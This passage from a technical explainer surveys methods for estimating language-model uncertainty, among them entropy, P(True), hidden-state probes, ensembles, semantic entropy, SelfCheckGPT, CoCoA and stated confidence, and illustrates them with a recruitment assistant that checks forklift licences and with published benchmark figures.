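They also divide each term by the length of the answer. Suppose only three answers are possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The true entropy is 0.94, and ten samples that split five, four and one give exactly that. But about 35% of the time, the rarest answer won't appear in ten samples, and then the estimate cannot exceed 0.92, whatever the mix of the other two. Real models spread some probability over many rare answers, each with a large negative logarithm, which is why Kuhn and colleagues consider the sum hard to estimate by sampling.

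A second estimator adds up the entropy of the full next-token distribution at every step of each sampled answer. Because it accounts for tokens the model could have picked but didn't, Malinin and Gales expect it to vary less when there are few samples. However, it needs the whole distribution, which a service that returns only the top five tokens doesn't provide. For models that write long chains of reasoning, researchers often use only one response and average its token entropies.

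Predictive entropy measures the model's uncertainty about a question as a whole rather than about a particular answer. It is also low whenever the model consistently makes the same mistake, as with the false rule about old forklift licences.

### One claim, many wordings

Kuhn and colleagues use a small example to show how entropy can overstate uncertainty in free text. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, so the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now puts 0.9 of its probability on the right city. Adding the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33. The result is called semantic entropy, which the next section covers.

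The simpler solution is to give the model no choice of wording. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters choose from lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. The largest models were well calibrated in this format. The researchers considered it crucial that the model saw the options before choosing.

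The recruitment assistant could likewise label its two verdicts A and B. Adding a third verdict such as "cannot tell" may be riskier. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse because the models chose it too rarely. The 52-billion-parameter model still chose it too rarely when given twenty worked examples. Current models may behave differently, but a company that relies on such an option should test whether the assistant uses it.

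### Asking the model to mark its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True). The model first answers a question, then receives a second prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and an instruction to label that answer (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability of the token for "True". This avoids much of the wording problem, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" should both get a high score. The method takes one more short pass through the model and needs access only to token probabilities.

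Without worked examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped with short answers, but less with computer code and written-out mathematics. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are harder for it to judge than someone else's, because it tends to produce errors that it already rates as plausible.

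Those models date from 2022, and P(True) has since done poorly on reasoning models, as the comparison at the end of this section shows. P(True) is also limited because the same model produces and evaluates the verdict. If the assistant's model has wrongly learned that old licences have lapsed, it will apply the same false rule when evaluating its verdict.

### Probes on hidden states

As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, often thousands of them, for every token. This vector is the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the answer from it, typically by logistic regression:

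$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and the weights $w$ and $b$ come from training. The company could store a hidden state for each judgment that recruiters had checked, then fit the weights to their marks. Running the probe afterwards costs next to nothing. But it requires white-box access, and 1,000 checked judgments aren't many when $w$ has several thousand entries. Such a probe can easily fit accidents of the sample, so the company would have to restrain the weights and test it on separate cases.

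Kadavath and colleagues also developed P(IK), the probability that "I know", an early method similar to these probes. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output to predict the share that were correct from the question alone. They also retrained the rest of the model, which an ordinary probe leaves unchanged. A system could use such a score before generating an answer.

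P(IK) carried over only partly to new tasks. After training on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on held-out trivia but 0.61 on predicting missing words in passages. Training on several kinds of task, including that one, raised the second figure to 0.85. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version ranked questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its probabilities were less accurate than after the broader training, with a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.042.

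*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) removed the need for correctness labels. It computed semantic entropy for a set of questions by repeated sampling, divided the results into high and low, and trained a logistic regression probe to predict the category from the hidden states of a single run. It tested every layer, and also tested hidden states from before the answer began. Only training requires repeated sampling, so a new question needs just one run. Because the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, which is low for errors that the model repeats consistently, it will probably miss many of those errors too.

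Liang and colleagues classify 34 of the 41 hidden-state methods in their survey as stand-ins of this sort, which estimate a property of the model's outputs, such as correctness or the spread of answers. They also warn that probes trained on labelled data generalise poorly.

### Where in the network the signal arises

Liang and colleagues distinguish four sources of information about a model's uncertainty: the contributions of individual network components, the hidden states those contributions sum to, the token probabilities computed from those states, and the meanings of the resulting answers. Each is a function of the one before, so information can be lost at each step but not added. Hidden states may therefore contain information that token probabilities lack.

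The researchers measured the loss by training probes to predict correctness from each kind of information, together with all the kinds closer to the final answer. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.871 using the meanings of sampled answers. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, hidden states to 0.908 and component contributions to 0.910. Hidden states helped most among answers with high token probability, where help is most useful. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC ranged only from 0.796 to 0.807. The models were small and from 2024, but the pattern makes sense because a lettered answer has no wording to discard when it is reduced to its meaning. Access to hidden states may therefore help less than expected for an assistant that outputs one of two verdicts.

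In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty from hidden states without labels or repeated sampling. For each layer, they use a matrix that describes how a small change in the hidden state affects the final layer on average. The matrix lets them find the direction in a middle layer that makes a given word more likely at the output. They subtract the directions for words that express certainty from those for words that express doubt, which gives four axes: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. To calculate their score, U-Lens, they measure how far the hidden state points along these axes at the end of the model's reasoning and multiply the result by the average token entropy. They take the hidden state from two-thirds of the way through the network because the last layers mostly encode the next token.

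A correlation between hidden states and errors could be incidental. To test whether the axes affect what the model does, Braun and colleagues added them to the hidden states during a run and found that this could make a model hesitate over simple questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Researchers pushed its hidden states towards low or high confidence on 500 questions that it was free to decline. It declined 66.5% of them at one extreme and 7.0% at the other. The effect was strongest at intermediate layers.

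These experiments show that something like confidence exists inside the network and influences behaviour, but not that it tracks whether the model is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues for the distinction in its title using the newer Gemma 4 31B. The researchers isolated the part of the model's stated confidence separate from its token-based confidence, and found that changing this part alone altered whether the model answered or declined. An internal signal may therefore reliably predict what the model is about to do without reliably indicating whether it is right.

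### Several models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of models that developers train separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Averaging their probabilities gives the ensemble's answer. Malinin and Gales, who worked on translation and speech recognition, use the disagreement between members to separate the two sources of uncertainty:

$$\underbrace{H\Bigl[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(y\mid x)\Bigr]}_{\text{total}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\bigl[p_m(y\mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;=\; \text{epistemic}$$

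The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the $M$ members. Suppose the recruitment company had two models, and each gave a probability that a qualification was shown:

| Application | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions "the safety course", no level | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
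| Names an unfamiliar certificate | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 in both rows. In the first row, both models' predictions indicate that the application is ambiguous, but in the second the models make confident, opposite predictions, which suggests that the training data weren't enough to determine the answer.

Liang and colleagues add that the division depends on the set-up, since uncertainty that looks irreducible may disappear once the model gets more information. A scan of the certificate would remove the uncertainty about the first application. Disagreement between the members is informative only if they can differ. If they all learned from texts that contain the false rule about old licences, they will all reject the licence, and the difference will be close to zero.

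With free text, estimating the entropies again requires sampling. To estimate the disagreement properly, the company would have to sample from every ensemble member separately. Malinin and Gales describe a version that needs less computation because it reuses samples from the averaged model, but its estimate doesn't converge to the right value however many samples are used.

Full ensembles are rare for large language models because they require training several models, at a cost Kuhn and colleagues call "often prohibitive", and running every query through all of them. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one model. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Leaving dropout on after training makes each run slightly different, so repeated runs can stand in for the members of an ensemble. The method requires access to the network's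 internals, a model trained with dropout, and several runs per question. *The Origins of Stochasticity* rates its computational demands as high, like those of full ensembles.

Developers can also train several small sets of additional weights on top of one frozen model, a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This takes far less computation, but the resulting models share everything the frozen model has learned, including its mistakes. Developers can use even less computation by adding small random changes to a finished model's weights and measuring how much its predictions change.

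### How much the access buys

Braun and colleagues compared many of these scores on the same responses from three open reasoning models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. The questions came from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, graduate-level subjects and olympiad mathematics. The researchers included the number of tokens in the response as a score, counting longer responses as less certain. This score requires no access to token probabilities or internal activations.

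| Score | What it needs | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | A token count | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, a second pass | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| Average token log-probability | Token probabilities | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Average token entropy | Full token distributions | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Random weight changes | Weights, five extra passes | 0.696 | 0.602 |
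| U-Lens | Hidden states, full token distributions | 0.711 | 0.693 |

Length alone did slightly better than average log-probability, which ranks responses exactly as perplexity does. Wrong responses tend to be longer, so a score can do well partly by tracking length. For the last column, Braun and colleagues sorted responses into ten groups by length and compared them only within each group. Length then fell almost to chance, as it should. The method based on random weight changes had beaten average log-probability and average token entropy, but it now fell below both. U-Lens still did well and came first on all three models, but the researchers say it is "not a calibrated safety detector". They also left out truncated and unparseable responses, which a deployed system would still have to handle.

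Length is a real signal and is fine to use. But a provider that pays for white-box access, or cites an internal score as evidence, should check how much better the score performs than a token count on the provider's own cases.

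## Estimates from agreement among repeated answers

A company that sees only a model's text can still ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact and differ if it is guessing, because then no single guess has most of the probability. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) contrasts "Lionel Messi is a", which a model will probably complete with "footballer", with "John Smith is a", which could continue in many ways.

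Models tend to answer even when they have no basis for an answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links this to training that rewards fluent answers over declining to answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call the resulting errors confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next.

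Methods that measure agreement all rely on it as evidence of correctness. But a model may repeat the same wrong answer, or its answers may vary only because the question is ambiguous.

### Semantic entropy

To measure agreement in free text, software has to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues do this with an entailment model, a small classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. Their algorithm runs as follows:

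1. Sample $M$ answers to the question, at a temperature above 0.
2. Test pairs of answers for entailment in both directions. The classifier sees the question with each answer, because "Paris" alone makes no claim.
3. Put two answers in the same group if each follows from the other.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
5. Take the entropy over the groups.

In symbols, with $c$ for a group and $s$ for an answer,

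$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities so that they add up to 1. They also give a discrete version for services that don't return token probabilities, in which $p(c \mid x)$ is the share of samples in the group.

Suppose the recruitment company asks its assistant ten times when an applicant's forklift licence expires, and gets ten differently worded answers. Seven give March 2027, two give only 2027, and one gives 2024. "March 2027" implies "2027", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the algorithm forms three groups. The discrete semantic entropy is

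$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the highest value that ten samples can produce, even though nine of the ten answers agree on the year.

Semantic entropy gives a single score for the question. To score a particular answer, the company can use the share of samples in that answer's group, which is 0.7 for March 2027. If the assistant outputs only "shown" or "not shown", the company doesn't need an entailment model, because it can count how often each output occurs.

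### The founding experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each of about 8,000 trivia questions and about 8,000 questions on short passages. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia and 0.77 on the passages, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for length-normalised predictive entropy, and 0.79 and 0.66 for counting the groups of answers with the same meaning. On trivia, the model's answers fell into 3.9 groups on average when it got the question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right.

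Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test, which appeared in *Nature*. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the passages that some of these questions came with, because with the passages the models made too few errors to study. For each question they marked one answer generated at a temperature of 0.1 and computed the entropy from ten more at a temperature of 1. GPT-3.5 judged entailment and GPT-4 judged correctness. These are the averages over all 30 combinations of model and question set:

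| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning helped much more here than in the earlier experiment, probably because the models answered in full sentences, which can be worded in more ways. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the full one. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different set, while semantic entropy needs no training questions.

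All of these models are now obsolete. Researchers have since kept the basic idea but disagreed about how to group the answers, whether to score the question or the answer, and how many errors they can detect by measuring agreement.

### Similarity as a matter of degree

Sorting answers into groups requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing, but some answers are only partly similar, such as "Olympia" and "Greece" when the question is which city had Zeus as its patron. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, therefore treat the answers as points in a graph and connect each pair by a line whose weight $w_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is their similarity. They calculate the similarity by averaging the probability that the first answer entails the second and the probability that the second entails the first.

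In the licence example, if the entailment model is certain every time, "March 2027" and "2027" have a similarity of 0.5, because one direction scores 1 and the other 0. The degree score of an answer is its average similarity to all $m$ answers, itself included:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_{jk}$$

Each "March 2027" answer scores (7 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.8, each "2027" answer scores 0.55, and the "2024" answer scores 0.1. The corresponding group shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The vaguer "2027" answers score higher than their group share because they are compatible with the majority answer.

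Lin and colleagues also estimate the number of distinct meanings as $\sum_k \max(0, 1-\lambda_k)$, where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. With yes-or-no similarities, this formula counts the groups exactly. In the example, it gives about 2.2, while strict grouping gives 3. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes two related scores. Eccentricity turns the graph into coordinates and measures how far answers lie from the centre. Kernel Language Entropy spreads similarity through the graph as heat would spread, then takes the entropy of the resulting matrix.

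On trivia questions with LLaMA 13B, Lin and colleagues could raise accuracy from 62% to around 90% by keeping only the half of the answers with the best degree scores. The choice of graph formula mattered less than the choice of similarity measure. Measuring entailment between answers worked better than checking for the absence of contradiction, since bad answers don't have to conflict. For example, when they asked a model why the plague in Athens was so devastating, its answers included "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds", which don't contradict each other.

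### Long answers, claim by claim

A paragraph can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so a single score for the whole text is of limited use. Manakul and colleagues score each sentence. SelfCheckGPT generates a main answer at temperature 0 and 20 further answers at temperature 1, then checks each sentence $r_i$ of the main answer against every sample $S^n$. One version averages the probability that they conflict:

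$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradiction} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

Another version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, counting "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. The researchers tested this version and the contradiction version on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly biographies. Annotators had found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of flagged sentences that contain errors as the threshold for flagging loosens. A random score would get 73. The language-model version got 93.4, the contradiction version 92.5, and the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities 87.5.

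Uncertainty may need to be estimated for each claim, because one sentence can contain several. If the assistant writes, "The applicant holds a counterbalance licence, issued in 2022 and valid until March 2027", it makes three claims, and any of them could be false. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, they had a model write six questions to which the claim could be the answer, and asked GPT-4 each question three times. They computed semantic entropy over the three answers plus the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. They used questions because regenerating a sentence didn't reliably test the same claim; the new sentence might be about the person's family when the original was about their job. The method separated true from false claims better than P(True) or simply asking the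 model whether the claim was likely to be true. The main source of error was the question writing, since some questions missed the point of the claim.

Another option for long texts needs less computation. SelfCheckGPT compares one main answer with the samples, whereas *LUQ* (2024) averages entailment over all pairs of answers. This gives one uncertainty score for the whole question but doesn't show where the error is.

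### Changing the prompt

A model may repeat an answer because of a particular phrase in the prompt. Wang and Zhang therefore distinguish plain resampling from methods that also perturb the input, such as SPUQ and Inverse-Entropy. The recruitment company could ask whether the applicant "holds a valid forklift licence" and then whether the documents "permit this person to drive a forklift", or it could reorder the documents. If the verdict changes, the original agreement depended on the wording or the document order. But the new wording has to keep the meaning. A forklift permit for one site isn't a general licence, so a careless paraphrase can produce disagreement where the model has made no mistake.

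Another kind of perturbation removes evidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026) study systems that answer questions about an image with the help of retrieved text. They keep the answer fixed and recompute its token probabilities without the image, without the text, and without either. A small trained model turns these three sets of probabilities and the original set into a score, which reached an average AUROC of 0.88 when the training and test conditions matched. Results were mixed when they applied the scorer to a different answering model.

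The company can test the recruitment assistant this way by deleting the scanned licence from an application. If the assistant still outputs "shown" with the same probability, the verdict evidently didn't depend on the licence. This version needs token probabilities, but a company without them could compare the share of "shown" verdicts across repeated answers before and after the deletion.

### Agreement combined with token probability

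Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (*CoCoA*, 2025) found that semantic entropy often ranked answers worse than the plain probability of the answer given. They suggest two reasons. Semantic entropy averages over everything the model might have answered, although the user receives only one answer. Models also give very different probabilities to sentences that mean the same thing, so summing these probabilities can add more noise than information.

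Their method, CoCoA, starts from the answer $y_*$ that the user sees. It multiplies a token-based uncertainty score, such as the negative log-probability, by the answer's average dissimilarity to $M$ samples:

$$u(y_*) = -\ln p(y_* \mid x) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - g(y_*, y^{(i)})\bigr)$$

where $g$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. Suppose "March 2027" and "2024" both have a sequence probability of 0.36, so that the first factor is 1.02. With the similarities from the graph example, the average dissimilarity is 0.2 for "March 2027" and 0.9 for "2024", giving uncertainty scores of 0.20 and 0.92.

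Vashurin and colleagues compared the methods by rejecting the most uncertain answers, up to half of them, and measuring how much better the remaining ones were. On their scale, 0 is random rejection and 1 is a perfect ordering. These are the question-answering results for greedily decoded answers:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.423 | 0.439 |
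| Degree score | 0.406 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.409 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| CoCoA, using that probability | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.511 |

Vashurin and colleagues ranked semantic entropy below a score that needs no samples, which is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* results. The tests differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Vashurin and colleagues used base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and included multiple-choice questions, where grouping answers by meaning helps little. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) independently tested CoCoA in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, comparing it with stated confidence, sequence probability and plain agreement on four question-answering tasks. They found CoCoA best overall for both calibration and discrimination, but they used only one model, and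 Wang and Zhang's comparison of 24 black-box methods found no consistent winner.

### What the samples cost

With ten samples per question plus the answer itself, 1,000 applications require 11,000 generations. Kuhn and colleagues saw no significant gain beyond ten samples, and Lin and colleagues got useful rankings from three. But with three samples, discrete semantic entropy can only be 0, 0.64 or 1.10, which leaves little choice of threshold. The samples can run in parallel, so the delay need not grow elevenfold, but the score can't be computed until the slowest sample finishes. If the model writes out long reasoning before each verdict, the company pays for that reasoning eleven times.

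Comparing the answers usually takes little computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but two answers that mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other, so each new answer only needs to be compared with one member of each group of matching answers. If all ten agree, nine comparisons are enough. Checking claims takes more computation. SelfCheckGPT's language-model version needs about 160 queries for an eight-sentence passage with 20 samples, though it did nearly as well with four samples. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure requires 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a typical biography in their test.

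Once a company has the samples, it can compute several scores from them with little extra computation. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) combines semantic entropy, graph scores and a kernel score, all from the same 20 samples, into one confidence score. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software package that includes many of the methods. Its agreement scores work with any model, but CoCoA needs an interface that returns token probabilities. The package puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the scores look like probabilities but doesn't calibrate them.

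The entailment model also makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its decisions on each set of questions by hand and found 93% correct on trivia and 95% on the passages. At a temperature of 1.5, many of OPT's answers were nonsense, and the entailment model's accuracy fell to 61%. Wrongly separating two answers makes the language model look too uncertain, while wrongly merging them hides a real disagreement. The entailment model can also classify A as matching B and B as matching C, but not A as matching C, so the groups then depend on the order of comparison.

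Sometimes the right grouping depends on the purpose. Farquhar and colleagues report a false alarm in which some answers gave the year a television service launched and others gave the exact date. For the biographies in their study, they used a looser rule under which two answers match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would merge "March 2027" and "2027" and lower the entropy in the licence example from 0.80 to 0.33. The company could reasonably accept that grouping if the job starts in 2026 and lasts three months, but not if it runs until the summer of 2027.

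### Errors that repeat

The main objection to all these methods is that they miss repeated errors, such as the assistant's false rule about old forklift licences. If the assistant rejects a valid licence in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero. The CoCoA score is also zero, whatever the token probabilities are, because full agreement makes the second factor in its product zero.

Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, was no better than guessing at detecting errors that a model repeats in every sample. Across four open models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated errors. Values below 0.5 make sense because repeated errors are by definition unanimous, while correct answers sometimes vary.

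An overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the different kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. If the AUROC is 0.88 for varying errors and 0.45 for consistent ones, both within Tan and colleagues' ranges, the overall figure is 0.84 when 10% of a model's errors are consistent and 0.62 when 60% are. Varying errors became rarer in larger models but consistent ones did not, so agreement may well become a weaker signal as models improve, and a good AUROC measured on an old model may not hold for its successor.

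Farquhar and colleagues accept the limit. They designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, and argue that consistent errors have different causes and need separate treatment. They took its success on the models of the time as a sign that confabulations made up a large part of all errors. This is a fair defence of the method, but a recruiter needs to know whether the verdict is right, whatever the cause of any error.

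One possible remedy is to vary the question. Farquhar and colleagues propose cross-examining the model with rephrased questions and counterfactual scenarios. This can expose an answer that depends on the wording. It will help less when the model applies a false rule under any wording, although an indirect question, such as which older licences employers may still accept, might reveal a contradiction.

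A second model offers more independent evidence. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answers to another and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. For detecting consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on Qwen's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825, a probe on those of Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874, and combining the two reached 0.879. A company that rents its model could therefore run its own open model as the verifier without access to the rented model's hidden states, though it would still need labelled answers to train the probe. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between models in their consistent errors, but a false rule that is widespread online could still mislead both models.

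An outside source can reveal an error that every model shares. Manakul and colleagues first checked GPT-3's passages against GPT-3's own samples, then against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The correlation with human ratings of each passage was 0.78 using the samples and 0.86 using the article. For the recruitment assistant, the equivalent source would be the issuing body's register of valid licence types. The assistant must still find the right entry and apply it correctly, and Binz and colleagues warn that retrieved text can raise a model's confidence even when the answer is wrong. A register also covers only its own field, so the company would need another one for nursing registrations and may not find one for some foreign certificates.

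## Confidence the model states about itself, and how training changes it

A company can also ask the model how sure it is, which researchers call verbalised confidence. For example, the prompt can tell the recruitment assistant to end each judgment with a percentage for how likely the judgment is to be right. This takes a few extra tokens but needs no token probabilities or repeated runs. However, the model produces the percentage in the same way as the rest of its text, so any training that changes what it writes can also change the confidence it states.

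### Ways of asking

The simplest request is for one number after the answer. Wang and Zhang describe several refinements. The model can reason first, then answer, then give the number, in the hope that the written reasoning improves the estimate. Or it can list several candidate answers with a probability for each, which makes it consider alternatives and can reduce overconfidence. Asked when a forklift licence expires, the assistant might offer March 2027 at 0.70, June 2027 at 0.30 and March 2024 at 0.20. These add up to 1.2, although at most one date can be right. (The numbers in Wang and Zhang's own illustration have the same sum.)

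A stricter format requires the probabilities to add up to 1 and includes "none of the above" in case the right answer is missing from the list. The assistant might then give 0.62, 0.18 and 0.05 to the three dates and 0.15 to "none of the above". When the verdict can only be "shown" or "not shown", a single percentage gives the same information.

Models also express uncertainty in words, which software has to convert into numbers. For example, "I am not very sure" might become 0.3. People can assign these values by hand, or a second model can interpret each phrase in context. The company could also count how often checked judgments containing a given phrase were right. This last method seems the soundest because it bases the number on outcomes, but it needs enough checked judgments for every phrase.

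Papers don't always mean the same thing by "verbalized confidence". *EpiCaR* (2026), which trains models to reason with calibrated confidence, uses it for the probability a model gives the token "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. This measure is close to P(True) and requires token probabilities, so a company that sees only the model's text output can't use it.

### How good the stated numbers are

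Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2022 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target, as Damani, Puri and colleagues recount in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence stated by models tuned on human preferences was better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that stated confidence was still too high.

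Small models are still poor at stating how confident they should be. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

Large models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid one day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%. The worst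 was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but smaller model, at 0.367.

One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, got a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. Lower is better, and the score depends partly on how many answers are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 0.827 for every question would have given it a score of 0.143. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, so stating 0.705 for every question would have given a score of 0.208. The volunteer's actual score was about 0.10 lower than this baseline, while Gemini's was about 0.04 lower than its own. With one volunteer, this comparison is only suggestive.

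It is unclear whether longer reasoning improves calibration. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, but the improvement over low effort may come partly from better answers. Damani and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which deeper reasoning made models more overconfident and another in which slow thinking improved calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the laboratories' own reports that they checked. The laboratories have also released newer models than those in ConfidenceBench, so a company that uses one will have to measure its calibration.

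### Why predicting text favours calibration

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Training minimizes a penalty called the log score, the average of $-\ln \hat p(x)$ over the training texts $x$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $x$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for why this penalty produces calibrated probabilities.

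Take all the texts to which the model gives more than some chosen probability. Let $\hat P$ be the total probability that the model gives them, and $P$ the share of the training text that they actually make up. Now multiply the model's probabilities for these texts by a factor $s$ and rescale everything so that it adds up to 1 again. The average penalty changes by

$$\Delta(s) = \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\hat P\bigr) - P\ln s$$

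and the slope of this at $s=1$ is $\hat P - P$. If the model gives the texts a probability of 0.8 and they make up 0.7 of the data, the slope is 0.1, and shrinking their probabilities slightly would lower the penalty. Training that can make such simple adjustments will keep making them until $\hat P$ and $P$ agree. Kalai and colleagues point out that agreement at one cut-off is a weaker property than an ECE of zero.

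The model matches how often people write something, which can differ from how often it is true. On multiple-choice exams the two are presumably almost the same, because texts that contain exam questions mostly give the right letter. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 has a well-known pair of plots for this kind of question, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots show that the model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and visibly less so afterwards.

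### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train the model further on people's preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and a program rewards the good ones. Neither method requires the model's probabilities to match how often each answer is right. As in Wagner and Abend's example of the biased coin, a model rewarded only for right answers earns the most by always giving the most likely one, so the probability it assigns to that answer's tokens approaches 1 even if the answer is often wrong.

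The effect also appears in newer, smaller models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On 500 multiple-choice questions, the gap between the probability the models gave their chosen option and their accuracy was 9.3 percentage points wider after preference training than just before it. The problem may be partly superficial, since Moon notes that Kadavath and colleagues (2022) removed the apparent miscalibration of preference-tuned models by adjusting a single temperature. Where that holds, a company with access to token probabilities can correct them by temperature scaling.

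A model's stated confidence can fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. The trained model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same figures. The untrained model's ECE was higher, at 0.53, and it fell mainly because the trained model got more answers right. But on six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

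### The case against grading by accuracy

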